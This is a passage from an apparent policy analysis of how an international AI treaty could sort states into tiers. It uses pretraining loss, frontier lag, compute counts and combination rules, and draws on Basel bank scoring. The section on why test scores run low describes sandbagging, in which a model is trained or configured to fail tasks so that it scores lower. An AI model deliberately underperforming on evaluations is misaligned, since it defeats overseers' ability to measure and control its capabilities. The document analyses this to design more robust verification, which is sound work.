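Measuring pretraining loss requires no tasks. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The tester gives the model the start of a text it has not seen, takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct next token, and repeats this for every token. The loss is the average of these values, and lower is better. If the correct tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the values would be 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, and the loss would be 0.80. Perplexity expresses the same result as e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 2.2, which means the model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

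In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed using this number to slow development in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). He published OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5 and asked developers to agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

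In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis of his data on the 13 models, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Perplexity improved by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. The test text came from OpenAI's own codebase, so the trend may differ for other kinds of text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes from the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little test data.

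The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged the proposal good but less good than other ways of slowing development (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). They worry that developers would keep discovering better training methods while a limit held, and that progress could jump once someone broke or relaxed the limit or stole the methods. They also think it plausible that further training could turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. They would want a third party to judge compliance, which Pachocki's post did not provide for.

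They also describe how a developer could cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would easily notice that trick. Catching subtler ones would require inspecting the training code and data, and perhaps training the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities.

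Kaplan, whose disclosure about training compute came in the same article, responded with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections. The Japanese news site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), summarises them. Loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, developers can move the number by changing how they train or test, and a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Kaplan's examples make the first objection hard to dismiss:

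| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. These scores come from Anthropic's adaptation of the Epoch index, which adds many internal benchmarks. They are not directly comparable with the public scores, according to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the organisation.

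If a treaty used loss alone and put the upper tier at 0.89 or below, a state whose best model was GPT-4.5 would enter that tier, while a state with the more capable o3 would stay out. Loss is worth reporting as an early sign of what a developer could build next, but it should not decide a state's tier by itself.

### Which models belong to a state

All of these proposals concern laboratories, whereas a treaty would have to compare developers in different countries on one scale. Under Pachocki's plan, a company could compare each new model with its own earlier ones, and oaoage notes that the published losses allow only this comparison, because each company measures loss with its own code. Between companies, only the slopes of the curves are comparable.

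Comparing models by loss would require a common test text. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble one fairly easily for the leading companies. It would be harder among states, because a mostly English text would make a model trained mainly on Arabic or Chinese look weak. Developers also split text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove much of that difference. Testers would also have to choose languages for capability tests, but they can run those tests on the finished product without access to the raw model.

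A laboratory decides for itself whether to cross a limit, so a government might discover that it had changed tier because a private company finished a training run. The simplest rule would give each state the score of its best model, but the treaty would then have to define which state each model belongs to.

Epoch AI's index data list Google DeepMind under both Britain and the United States. DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro led the index in December 2025 with a score of 154, so the two countries shared first place. Among models listed only under Britain, the best is Stable Beluga 2, from 2023, with 117. Whether Britain counts as a leading AI power or as years behind therefore depends on how models are assigned to countries.

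A treaty could reasonably assign a model both to the home state of the company that ultimately controls it and to any state where the developer's staff did a large part of the training work, since both governments can regulate the people involved. Under this rule, Britain might have to license the work done in London without being responsible for Google's data centres in Iowa. As with rented chips, counting a model for two states does no harm when each state is measured against a fixed threshold. The staff test would also stop a developer from avoiding stricter rules by moving its registered office to a state in the basic tier.

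Unreleased models should count as well. Otherwise, a state could delay graduation by keeping its best model private while its companies used that model for research. Cotra and Denain's chart includes an OpenAI model that the company was still using only internally. METR (2026) had assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 by 23 September, although its summary did not appear until 9 November. A treaty could count a model from the date its developer first uses it for its own work. Verifying that date would require access that outsiders rarely get. METR saw internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

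Downloadable models create the opposite problem. When a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, making it "open-weight", anyone can copy the model and run it on their own machines. If possessing a model counted, one release in China would raise the score of every country that could download it, and states that had never trained a model would graduate at the same time. A state should get a foreign model's score only if its own developers have substantially improved the model.

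That exception matters because further training can improve a model so much. The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 came with almost no change in pretraining loss, so a developer who downloaded a strong raw model might achieve a large gain without doing its own pretraining. One could run the same tests on the original and the modified model, and attribute the modified one to the state of the developer who modified it if the gain exceeded the margin of error. If the original is dangerous enough to justify strict duties, those duties should fall on the state whose developer plans to release it, since moving other states to a new tier after the release will not withdraw the copies.

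A capability test also captures gains from distillation, which compute counts miss. A state whose developers distilled a stronger foreign model would receive their own model's score, however little compute it took to train. That score may overstate what the developers could do alone, because they might fall behind if they lost access to the stronger model. But their model would still have the abilities measured by the test in the meantime, so it makes sense to count it in full.

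### Frontier lag

Frontier lag expresses these scores as time. It is the number of months from the date when any model in the world first matched or passed the state's best score to the date of the reading. It is easy to explain to a government and does not depend on the units of the index.

In Epoch AI's scores for December 2025, China's best model was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, at 145.3. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level on 16 April 2025, so on 17 December China's lag was eight months. But Qwen3-Max's score had a wide confidence interval, from 139.5 to 152.5. The lag would have been 12 months at the lower end and one month at the upper end. Another Alibaba model had almost the same score but a narrower interval, which gives a lag of 6 to 12 months. A treaty could require enough tests to narrow the interval before a measurement had any legal effect.

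The gap appears to have shrunk since then. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. China's lag on those scores was therefore at most about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. These figures are not strictly comparable with the eight months from Epoch's index, which uses different scores. The gap also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer one in cybersecurity that October.

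Suppose the model treaty also moved a state to the upper tier when its lag fell below six months. State C, with a lag of three months, would move up immediately despite its modest compute. If C had merely downloaded Kimi, the attribution rule would keep it out of the upper tier. Without that rule, the six-month threshold would have put every state in the upper tier in December 2026.

Lag is more reliable than an absolute score when the measurement is biased. If METR has overestimated the human time for all its tasks by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long, but the order in which models reached a given level is unchanged. Random errors in a single model's score can still distort the lag. C's three-month lag could easily be one month or seven if its confidence interval were as wide as those of the Chinese models.

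The main drawback of lag is that it measures only relative position. With the time horizon doubling every 3.6 months, a state that stayed seven months behind for a year would never cross the six-month line, even though its own horizon would grow about tenfold. If the leaders paused instead, a state that drew level with them a year later would have a lag of twelve months, because the leaders had reached that score a year earlier. It would stay out of the upper tier although no model in the world was better than its own. The treaty would therefore have to set the lag at zero for any state whose best model matches the current best in the world. Lag also depends on which models it is measured against. If the leading companies' unreleased models are four months ahead of their public ones, State C would be about seven months behind the true frontier and would stay out of the upper tier. Measuring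 lag against released models while counting each state's unreleased ones would prevent this.

### Why test scores tend to be too low

A model's result depends on the help it gets. Testers can give it better instructions, software tools, more attempts or more time to reason. Finding what brings the best performance is called elicitation. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives separate forecasts for low and high elicitation because the same models can get very different results. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that many scores in their data come from outside sources that did not use the same set-up for every model. For a treaty, testers would need a common minimum of tools and computing budget per task, and developers should be free to add anything that improves the score.

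States that wanted to avoid graduation would hardly use that freedom. They could submit a poorly configured model, or one trained to fail certain tasks. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. It is harder to detect than ordinary benchmark cheating, which means training a model on the test questions to raise its score, because a failed task may look like a real limit on the model's ability. Secret test questions help against inflated scores but do little against a model trained to do badly at a whole type of work.

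A high score is therefore much stronger evidence than a low one. If State C's model completes a 20-hour task under supervision, the testers know that it can, but if it fails, they know only that it did not succeed with that set-up. C could make a three-month lag look like seven months by giving the testers a version of its model from four months earlier, without having to hide a data centre.

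## Combining several indicators into one classification

None of the measures discussed so far would classify States A, B and C correctly by itself. A treaty that uses several indicators needs a rule for combining them. Suppose the model treaty uses three indicators: compute stock by location, compute stock by use, and frontier lag. The threshold is 1,000,000 H100-equivalents for each measure of compute stock and six months for frontier lag.

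Under an any-of rule, a state moves to the upper tier when it crosses the threshold on any one indicator. An all-of rule requires it to cross every threshold, and a counting rule requires a set number, such as two of three. The UN uses an all-of rule for adding countries to its list of least developed countries and a counting rule for removing them. A country must meet criteria on income, human assets and vulnerability to join the list, but it can generally qualify to leave by passing the exit thresholds on two of the three. A weighted score combines the indicators into one number, which is compared with a single threshold. Under a presumption, one indicator provisionally places a state in the upper tier, and the others confirm or overturn that result.

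### The error arithmetic

Suppose each indicator flags 90% of the states that belong in the upper tier and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so a mistake in one indicator doesn't make a mistake in another more likely.

If each of three indicators independently misses 10% of the states that belong in a tier and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't, an any-of rule misses 0.1% of the states that belong (0.1³) and wrongly flags 14.3% of those that don't (1 − 0.95³). A two-of-three rule catches 97.2% of the states that belong, which is the sum of the 24.3% that exactly two indicators flag (3 × 0.9² × 0.1) and the 72.9% that all three flag (0.9³).

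The last two columns below apply these rates to 190 states, of which ten belong in the upper tier.

| Rule | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Missed, of 10 | Wrongly flagged, of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 90% | 5% | 1.0 | 9 |
| Any of three | 99.9% | 14.3% | 0.01 | 26 |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 0.7% | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| All three | 72.9% | about 0.01% | 2.7 | 0.02 |

Because so few states belong in the upper tier, even a modest error rate would mean that most of the states placed there don't belong. Under the any-of rule, about 26 of the 36 states in the tier would be there by mistake. The actual number of mistakes would probably be lower, because no indicator is likely to flag a country with a few hundred chips and no models of its own.

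The two-of-three rule looks much the best only if the indicators' errors are independent. Here they would not be, because both compute counts would rely on the same chip declarations, so a hidden data centre could lower both. In the extreme case, the two counts always make the same errors and only the lag's errors are independent. The counts then always give the same classification, so they determine every two-of-three result and the lag has no effect.

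| Rule | Caught, independent errors | Caught, two err together | Wrongly flagged, independent errors | Wrongly flagged, two err together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of three | 99.9% | 99% | 14.3% | 9.8% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 90% | 0.7% | 5% |
| All three | 72.9% | 81% | about 0.01% | 0.3% |

A two-of-three rule is now no better than a single indicator. Adding more capability tests would not help much, because the Epoch index and METR's time horizon largely agree, and a state that submits a weakened model lowers its results on both. Drafters could group related indicators and count each group once. But compute and capability are only two groups, so a majority rule would need a third kind of evidence, perhaps research spending or staff.

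Some rules are also easier to evade than others. A state above all three thresholds can escape an all-of rule by bringing one indicator below its threshold, and it can choose whichever is easiest to lower. It would have to lower two indicators to escape a two-of-three rule, and all three to escape an any-of rule.

### Weights, scales and averages

A weighted score must put chips and months on a common scale. Dividing each compute count by 1,000,000 gives a score of 1 at the threshold. For the lag, one could subtract the number of months from 12 and divide by 6, with a minimum of zero. A state six months behind the frontier then scores 1, and a state level with it scores 2. The lag could have half the weight and each compute count a quarter, with a state moving up when its weighted total reaches 1.

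State C scores 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.95, just short of the upper tier. An equally natural scale for the lag, six divided by the number of months, also gives 1 at six months, but it scores C's three-month lag as 2 instead of 1.5. That raises C's total to 1.20 and moves it into the upper tier. The weights matter as much as the scale. On the original scale, weighting the three indicators equally would lower C's score to 0.77.

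These totals are arithmetic means, so a high reading on one indicator can make up for a low reading on another. If State B hosted four million chips instead of 1.2 million, it would enter the upper tier on its chip count alone, without training any large models. A geometric mean prevents this by raising each reading to the power of its weight and multiplying the results, so a zero on any indicator makes the score zero. The UN's Human Development Index switched to a geometric mean in 2010 so that a high income could no longer fully offset poor schooling.

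However, countries want a high score on that index, while a state close to a treaty threshold wants a low one. If C moved all but 10,000 of its home chips to rented sites abroad and kept using them, its geometric score would fall from 0.68 to 0.35, while its arithmetic score would fall only from 0.95 to about 0.92. A geometric mean would therefore give a state an incentive to drastically reduce one indicator.

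### How the Basel Committee scores banks

The closest working precedent for a weighted score comes from banking. The Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors agree international standards, uses one to identify banks whose failure could damage the world economy. These banks have to hold extra capital. The method in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* gives 20% of the score to each of five categories:

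- size
- cross-border activity
- interconnectedness, meaning financial ties to other institutions
- substitutability, meaning how hard it would be to replace the bank's services
- complexity

The five categories contain 13 indicators. A bank's score on each indicator is its share of the total for a large sample of banks, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures scores 300 for size. The Committee averages the indicator scores within each category, with slightly different weights for substitutability, and then averages the category scores.

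Banks that score 130 or more go into buckets 100 points wide. The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee, lists extra capital of 1% of risk-weighted assets for the lowest bucket, then 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 3.5% for each higher bucket in turn. In the November 2026 list of 29 banks, BNP Paribas moved up one bucket and Japan's MUFG moved down one, according to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026). Complexity indicators had the largest effect on the changes in scores.

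In 2013 the Basel Committee found that substitutability was affecting the results more than it had intended for banks that dominate payments, underwriting or the safekeeping of securities, so it capped that category at 500 points. The 2019 version of its *Global systemically important banks* gives the example of an invented bank that holds 20% of all assets in safekeeping. The bank's raw substitutability score is 836.6. Its final score is 283 with the cap, but would be 350 without it, which is one bucket higher. A similar cap would stop a huge stock of foreign-run chips from putting State B in the upper tier.

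Disputes over the choice of scale continue. The United States uses its own method alongside Basel's, and *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) reports that six American banks face higher requirements under it. One part of the American score divides a bank's short-term borrowing from wholesale markets by its risk-weighted assets. When regulators proposed removing that denominator, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported the change, while JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America raised concerns (Volkova, 2026, *Clash of titans*). A treaty that divided compute by population would probably cause similar disputes between small and large countries.

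Under the Basel scoring system, supervisors can also add a bank that scores below the cut-off or argue for a different bucket, but the Committee expects them to override the score only in exceptional cases. A home supervisor needs a stronger justification to propose a lower requirement for its own bank than a higher one, and the reverse applies to other authorities. A treaty could borrow this arrangement, since a government will usually want a light tier for itself and may want a strict one for its rivals, but any such discretion would make reclassification less automatic.

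### Banks near a threshold

Basel scores have relied on year-end figures, and some banks shrink their business just before that date. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, studied 70 large banks from 2010 to 2022. They compared banks close to a bucket threshold with banks further away, before and after the extra capital requirements took effect in 2016. The two groups behaved similarly before the change, but afterwards the banks near a threshold cut their derivatives significantly more at year-end. The study attributes about half of the year-end fall to the scoring rules, or €30 trillion in contract value, roughly 5% of the world total. A later brief by the same researchers, *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (2024), puts the effect at 3% to 5%. They also found weaker evidence of a similar pattern in repos, a form of short-term secured lending.

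A low weight evidently doesn't protect an indicator from manipulation. Derivatives make up only 6.67% of a bank's score, but a bank just above a threshold needs to lose only a few points to fall below it. Suppose a bank has a total score of 232 and scores 375 on derivatives. Cutting its derivatives by 12% for the reporting date would take 45 points off that indicator and 3 off the total. At 229, the bank would drop a bucket and its capital requirement would fall by half a percentage point.

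*Behind the scenes of the beauty contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues) also found larger year-end reductions at banks with more to gain, and *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?* (Pliszka and Schlam) found signs of the same behaviour. Naylor and colleagues cite an estimate by Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik that year-end reductions lowered requirements for up to 13 banks between 2014 and 2020, and that three escaped designation.

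The banking industry disputes this. ISDA's *Joint Response to BCBS G-SIB Window Dressing Consultation* (2024), which two other financial associations co-signed, argued that robust evidence was lacking. The Financial Services Forum's *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing* examined American data from 2018 to 2023 and found no clear case of systematic manipulation. The Forum represents the largest American banks, which have money at stake. Its data also start after the rules took effect, so they can't show whether the rules changed banks' behaviour. Naylor and colleagues have better evidence because they compared the same banks before and after the rules took effect.

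The Basel Committee (2024) proposed using averages over the year instead of year-end values. The Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments against window-dressing in October, and a consultation on the whole scoring method.

States would have similar opportunities under an AI treaty. For example, State C could let some of its leases lapse before the count. Combining indicators makes this harder only if a slight change in one of them can't change the result.

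### States A, B and C under each rule

To apply the rules, we assume that State A's firms use all the chips in A and no others. We also assume that A's best model is nine months behind the frontier and B's is more than a year behind. A should enter the upper tier when its chip stock reaches one million, B should stay out, and C should already be in.

| Rule | State A, at one million | State B | State C |
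|---|---|---|---|
| Any of three | Enters | Wrongly enters | Enters |
| Two of three | Enters | Stays out | Missed |
| All three | Missed | Stays out | Missed |
| Weighted score | Enters about four months late | Stays out | Missed, at 0.95 |
| Presumption | Enters | Stays out | Enters |

A two-of-three rule works for A because both compute counts cross their thresholds together, but it misses C, which passes only the frontier lag test. A treaty could fix this with an exception like the UN's, which lets a country leave the least developed countries list on income alone if its income is far enough above the threshold. A lag of three months or less could suffice by itself, though C's true lag might be longer than measured.

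Under the weighted score, A enters the upper tier only at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, because its nine-month lag lowers its total. Giving the lag more weight would move C into the upper tier but delay A's entry further.

The presumption in the table starts when a state crosses any line. It lapses if both of the other readings are below 0.25 on the scale used for the weighted score. B stays out because its other readings are 0.06 and zero, while C moves up because one of its readings is 0.65, although the other is only 0.15. The rule handles all three states correctly, but that is weak evidence for it, since anyone can choose a suitable cut-off after seeing the cases. The result also depends on which indicators can start the presumption. If only the count by location could start it, C would never face a presumption.

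### Choosing by the cost of mistakes

The choice of rule depends on how much worse it is to miss a state than to flag one wrongly. With ten states that belong in the upper tier, 180 that don't and independent errors, switching from two-of-three to any-of avoids 0.27 missed states on average but wrongly flags about 24 more. Any-of is therefore better than two-of-three only if a missed state does at least 90 times as much harm as a wrongly flagged one. All-of is best only if a missed state does less than about half as much harm as a wrongly flagged one. Between those ratios, two-of-three does the least expected harm. If two indicators always err together, any-of is best when a missed state is more than 9.5 times as harmful as a wrongly flagged one, and all-of is best when it is less.

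An any-of rule suits light duties such as reporting data centres, since a wrongly flagged state loses little. Basel similarly requires a bank to submit the full data if it is among the 75 largest, if it was on the previous year's list, or if national supervisors add it. The heavier capital requirement depends on the score. For licensing and inspections, two-of-three is a sensible starting point if drafters can find three sources of evidence whose errors are mostly independent. An exception for very short lags would cover states like C.

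An all-of rule is easy to evade, so it suits only duties that would do serious harm if a treaty body imposed them on the wrong state. Weighted scores work best when obligations can rise in small steps, as bank capital does, so that a small scoring error has a small effect. A presumption is useful when one indicator gives an early warning but also flags states like B. The change of tier remains automatic if the presumption is tested against fixed numbers, but if a panel decides whether it stands, states will argue over the panel's judgement.

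## Setting the line and keeping it current

All the combination rules used the model treaty's thresholds of one million H100-equivalents and a six-month lag. Drafters would still have to justify those numbers, and even a well-chosen number can be badly out of date within a year.

### Working back from the obligation

A treaty should set each threshold at the point where the duty it triggers becomes worth the burden. Reporting data centres takes little enough effort to require of almost any state that has one, but the threshold for inspections should be higher.

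Suppose the parties want inspectors in any state that could perform a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. That is the size at which *A Narrow Path* would prohibit training. The number of chips required is

N = R / (s × u × T)

Here R is the size of the run, s is the speed of one H100 (10¹⁵ operations a second), u is the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice (0.4), and T is the time in seconds (about 7.8 million). The run needs roughly 320,000 H100-equivalents. A state with one million could do it on a third of its chips and keep serving customers with the rest. The model treaty's threshold is therefore too high if any government would divert more than about a third of its national stock to one run, and reasonable otherwise.

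Choosing R is harder. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains the thresholds in the draft by MIRI's Scher and colleagues. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take, so they set the prohibition far below the frontier, at 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of that size costs around a million dollars. Monitoring starts at 10²² FLOP, high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident. MIRI acknowledges that higher thresholds are easier to police, since 100,000 chips working on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP are much easier to notice than 1,000 chips working on one of 10²⁴, but it gave this little weight.

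A line between tiers can be set less cautiously than MIRI's, because a state that crosses it has to accept licensing and inspectors rather than stop training.

### How a fixed stock line ages

A treaty can express a threshold as a fixed number, as a share of the world total, or as a distance from the frontier. A fixed number is the simplest because a state can check its position from its own records.

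If the world has 17.1 million H100-equivalents, the upper tier's threshold of one million equals 5.8% of the total. Epoch AI previously estimated that computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate, one million would be only 1.8% of the total a year later.

Newer figures point to slower growth. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It puts the rate for 2023 at roughly sixfold. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate, but it can grow faster than sales for a while. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025.

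| World growth per year | World total after one year | Share held by one million after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 43 million | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| 3-fold | 51 million | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| 3.3-fold | 56 million | 1.8% | 0.5% |

If the world's computing stock grew 2.5-fold in a year, a state with 400,000 H100-equivalents that kept pace would enter the upper tier, although its share of the world total would still be 2.3%. Many other states would follow. Kumar and Manning forecast the same pattern for individual models. They expect the number above a fixed training-compute line to rise by more each year than it did the year before.

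This is a fault for some obligations but not others. A million H100s can do at least as much in 2028 as in 2026, so a duty based on what the chips can do should still apply. But if the upper tier also brought a seat on a governing council or a larger share of the treaty's costs, a fixed line would soon give either to states with relatively little weight. It could also leave a small inspectorate with too many countries to visit.

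### How a fixed training line ages

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Ho and colleagues estimated that this algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a training-compute threshold would have to halve every 4.6 months (12 × ln 2 / ln 6) to keep covering models of the same capability.

Other estimates differ widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older figure of threefold a year. A review in Epoch AI's newsletter, where authors express their own views, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

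| Efficiency gain per year | Threshold must halve every | A line of 10²⁶ FLOP after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 months | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| 50-fold | 2.1 months | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² |

After two years, the highest of these lines is more than 600 times the lowest. The estimates are uncertain because companies rarely publish how much computation they used, and few benchmarks last long enough to show a trend. The estimates also miss much of the progress from reinforcement learning and other later training.

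MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an estimate above the top of that interval. For each level of capability, it tracks the models that reached that level with the least computation so far. The result is an average with subjective weights, but the method suits a treaty because it measures how little computation a follower needs to reach a level the leaders have already passed.

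A single rate may not suit every threshold either. The newsletter review describes experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older kind of network in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If gains also grow with scale in modern training, a threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP should fall faster than one at 10²². The experiments were far too small to show how much faster.

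With a fixed training line, more runs therefore cross the line over time, and the models below it also improve. Epoch AI estimates that the computation in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. With sixfold efficiency gains, a developer who stayed just under 10²⁶ FLOP for a year could then train a model that would have taken 6 × 10²⁶ at the start. That is more than the largest known run, Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶.

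Better algorithms also make a given stock of chips more powerful, so drafters must choose whether the stock line should represent a constant share of the world total or a constant level of capability that a state could train. The first option would raise the line from 1,000,000 to 2,500,000 H100-equivalents in a year, while the second would lower it to about 167,000. If the line fell at that rate, State C, whose firms use 650,000, would cross it after three months without adding chips, and State B's local firms, with 60,000, would cross it after about a year and a half.

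The cost of running models is falling quickly too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had fallen five- to tenfold a year. Part of that drop comes from market forces and better chips, so the figure overstates how much more a fixed number of H100-equivalents can do.

### What relative lines miss

A threshold of 5.8% of world capacity would keep the upper tier small, because no more than 17 states could be above it at once. On Epoch's customs-based shares, the United States has about 72% and China about 10%, which currently leaves room for at most three others.

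However, the line also rises with the world total. State A would cross the fixed line in a little over nine months, but if world capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, A would need about 40 months to reach 5.8% of it and would by then have some 22 million H100-equivalents. If world capacity grew as fast as A's, A would never graduate.

A share-based line also makes each state's tier depend on what other countries build, so the treaty body would need reliable figures for every large holder of chips, including any outside the treaty. It would also have to avoid counting rented chips twice.

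For training runs, a relative line could cover every run within a factor of ten of the largest so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that this would cover 14 to 16 models each year from 2025 to 2028. But one developer could move the line for everybody. If the largest run rose from 5 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would jump from 5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶, and states could avoid graduation because a company elsewhere had paid for one very large run. Using the median of the five largest runs would prevent this.

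If the line is set at six months of frontier lag, a state that stays seven months behind never crosses it, however dangerous its models become. If the leading models became able in January to give an amateur real help with making a biological weapon, that state would have its own model with that ability by August without changing tier. Such a model might be available for download even sooner. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by four months since January.

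A second, fixed capability line would close this gap. A state would enter the upper tier if its lag fell below six months or if its best model passed a set test of dangerous ability. The same either-or rule doesn't work for chips. As long as the world total grows, one million chips is always below 5.8% of it, so any state that meets the share test also meets the fixed one. It would be better to use the fixed line to determine who receives inspectors and the share to set votes and budget contributions.

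### How the drafts handle revision

Well before he co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, Andrea Miotti (2023) proposed a ban on AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulation above 10²¹ in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. In the draft, he recognises that dangerous systems will need less computation over time, and in its summary he expects both lines to be lowered. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban's threshold. They would also negotiate to create an agency responsible for adjusting both lines. The agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy superintelligence safely.

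The draft has no formula for these adjustments and no default if the parties disagree. Until the agency existed, a deadlocked conference would presumably leave the old number in place. The draft also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, which is out of date because developers now train mostly in 16-bit and 8-bit formats. A lawyer could argue that a modern training run contains hardly any FLOP under that definition. The later *A Narrow Path* raised the prohibition threshold to 10²⁷, a thousand times higher.

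Scher and colleagues' proposal would let the parties change its thresholds during negotiations or after the agreement takes effect. *Article IV* of the treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It website gives that power to a Technical Secretariat. MIRI imagines the agreement taking effect one to two years after the proposal. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could by then achieve what takes between 6 × 10²⁴ and 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP today.

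After that, their draft relies mainly on slowing how quickly the lines become outdated. It restricts research into better algorithms, and monitors would check that training runs between the two lines used only methods that existed before the agreement. If the restrictions worked, a fixed line could last for years. A treaty that only sorts states into tiers would not restrict that research, so its lines would have to move.

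### A formula or a panel

A formula agreed in advance is fast, and no state can block it later. But it can go badly wrong if it assumes a growth rate. Drafters who had raised a stock line sixfold a year, in keeping with chip sales in 2023, would have had a line almost six times too high after two years of 2.5-fold growth. It is safer to index the line to a measured total:

L(t) = L(0) × W(t) / W(0)

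Here L is the threshold and W is world capacity, which the treaty body would recalculate from declarations and customs data.

No comparable series exists for algorithmic efficiency. The treaty body could build one by finding, each year, the smallest training run that had reached a fixed test score, much as MIRI did. Distillation would distort the series. The Epoch newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training computation. One such model could lower the threshold more than thirtyfold, though a developer without access to a stronger model could not match it, so someone would have to decide which runs to leave out.

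Experts can make that kind of judgement, but their reviews may come too rarely. With sixfold annual gains, a threshold reset once a year is six times too high just before each review. Quarterly reviews would cut the error to a factor of about 1.6. If changes also need every state's agreement, a government close to the line can refuse them, as states could under the climate convention's annexes.

The best arrangement is probably a default formula that a panel can adjust within limits. The training line could fall by a factor of six each year unless the panel agreed on another factor between three and ten. After a year, a line of 10²⁶ FLOP would stand at 1.7 × 10²⁵ if the panel failed to agree, and between 10²⁵ and 3.3 × 10²⁵ if it agreed. States would know the range before they joined, and neither side in a dispute over the rate could gain much by stalling.

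Even this arrangement would work for only a limited time. After five years of sixfold cuts, the line would be at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in a little over three weeks. Inspectors could not find every run that small. If the treaty set a floor of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a thousand H100s can perform in a month, the default line would reach it after about two and a half years, and the parties would need a reliable capability test by then.

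## Timing the change: averaging, separate exit lines and grace periods

Even with a well-chosen threshold, a treaty must specify when crossing it takes effect. If a single reading above the threshold were enough, a counting error could move a state to a higher tier when it had never reached the threshold. Requiring several years of data would let State A's stock grow many times larger before any new duty applied.

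### The delay from averaging

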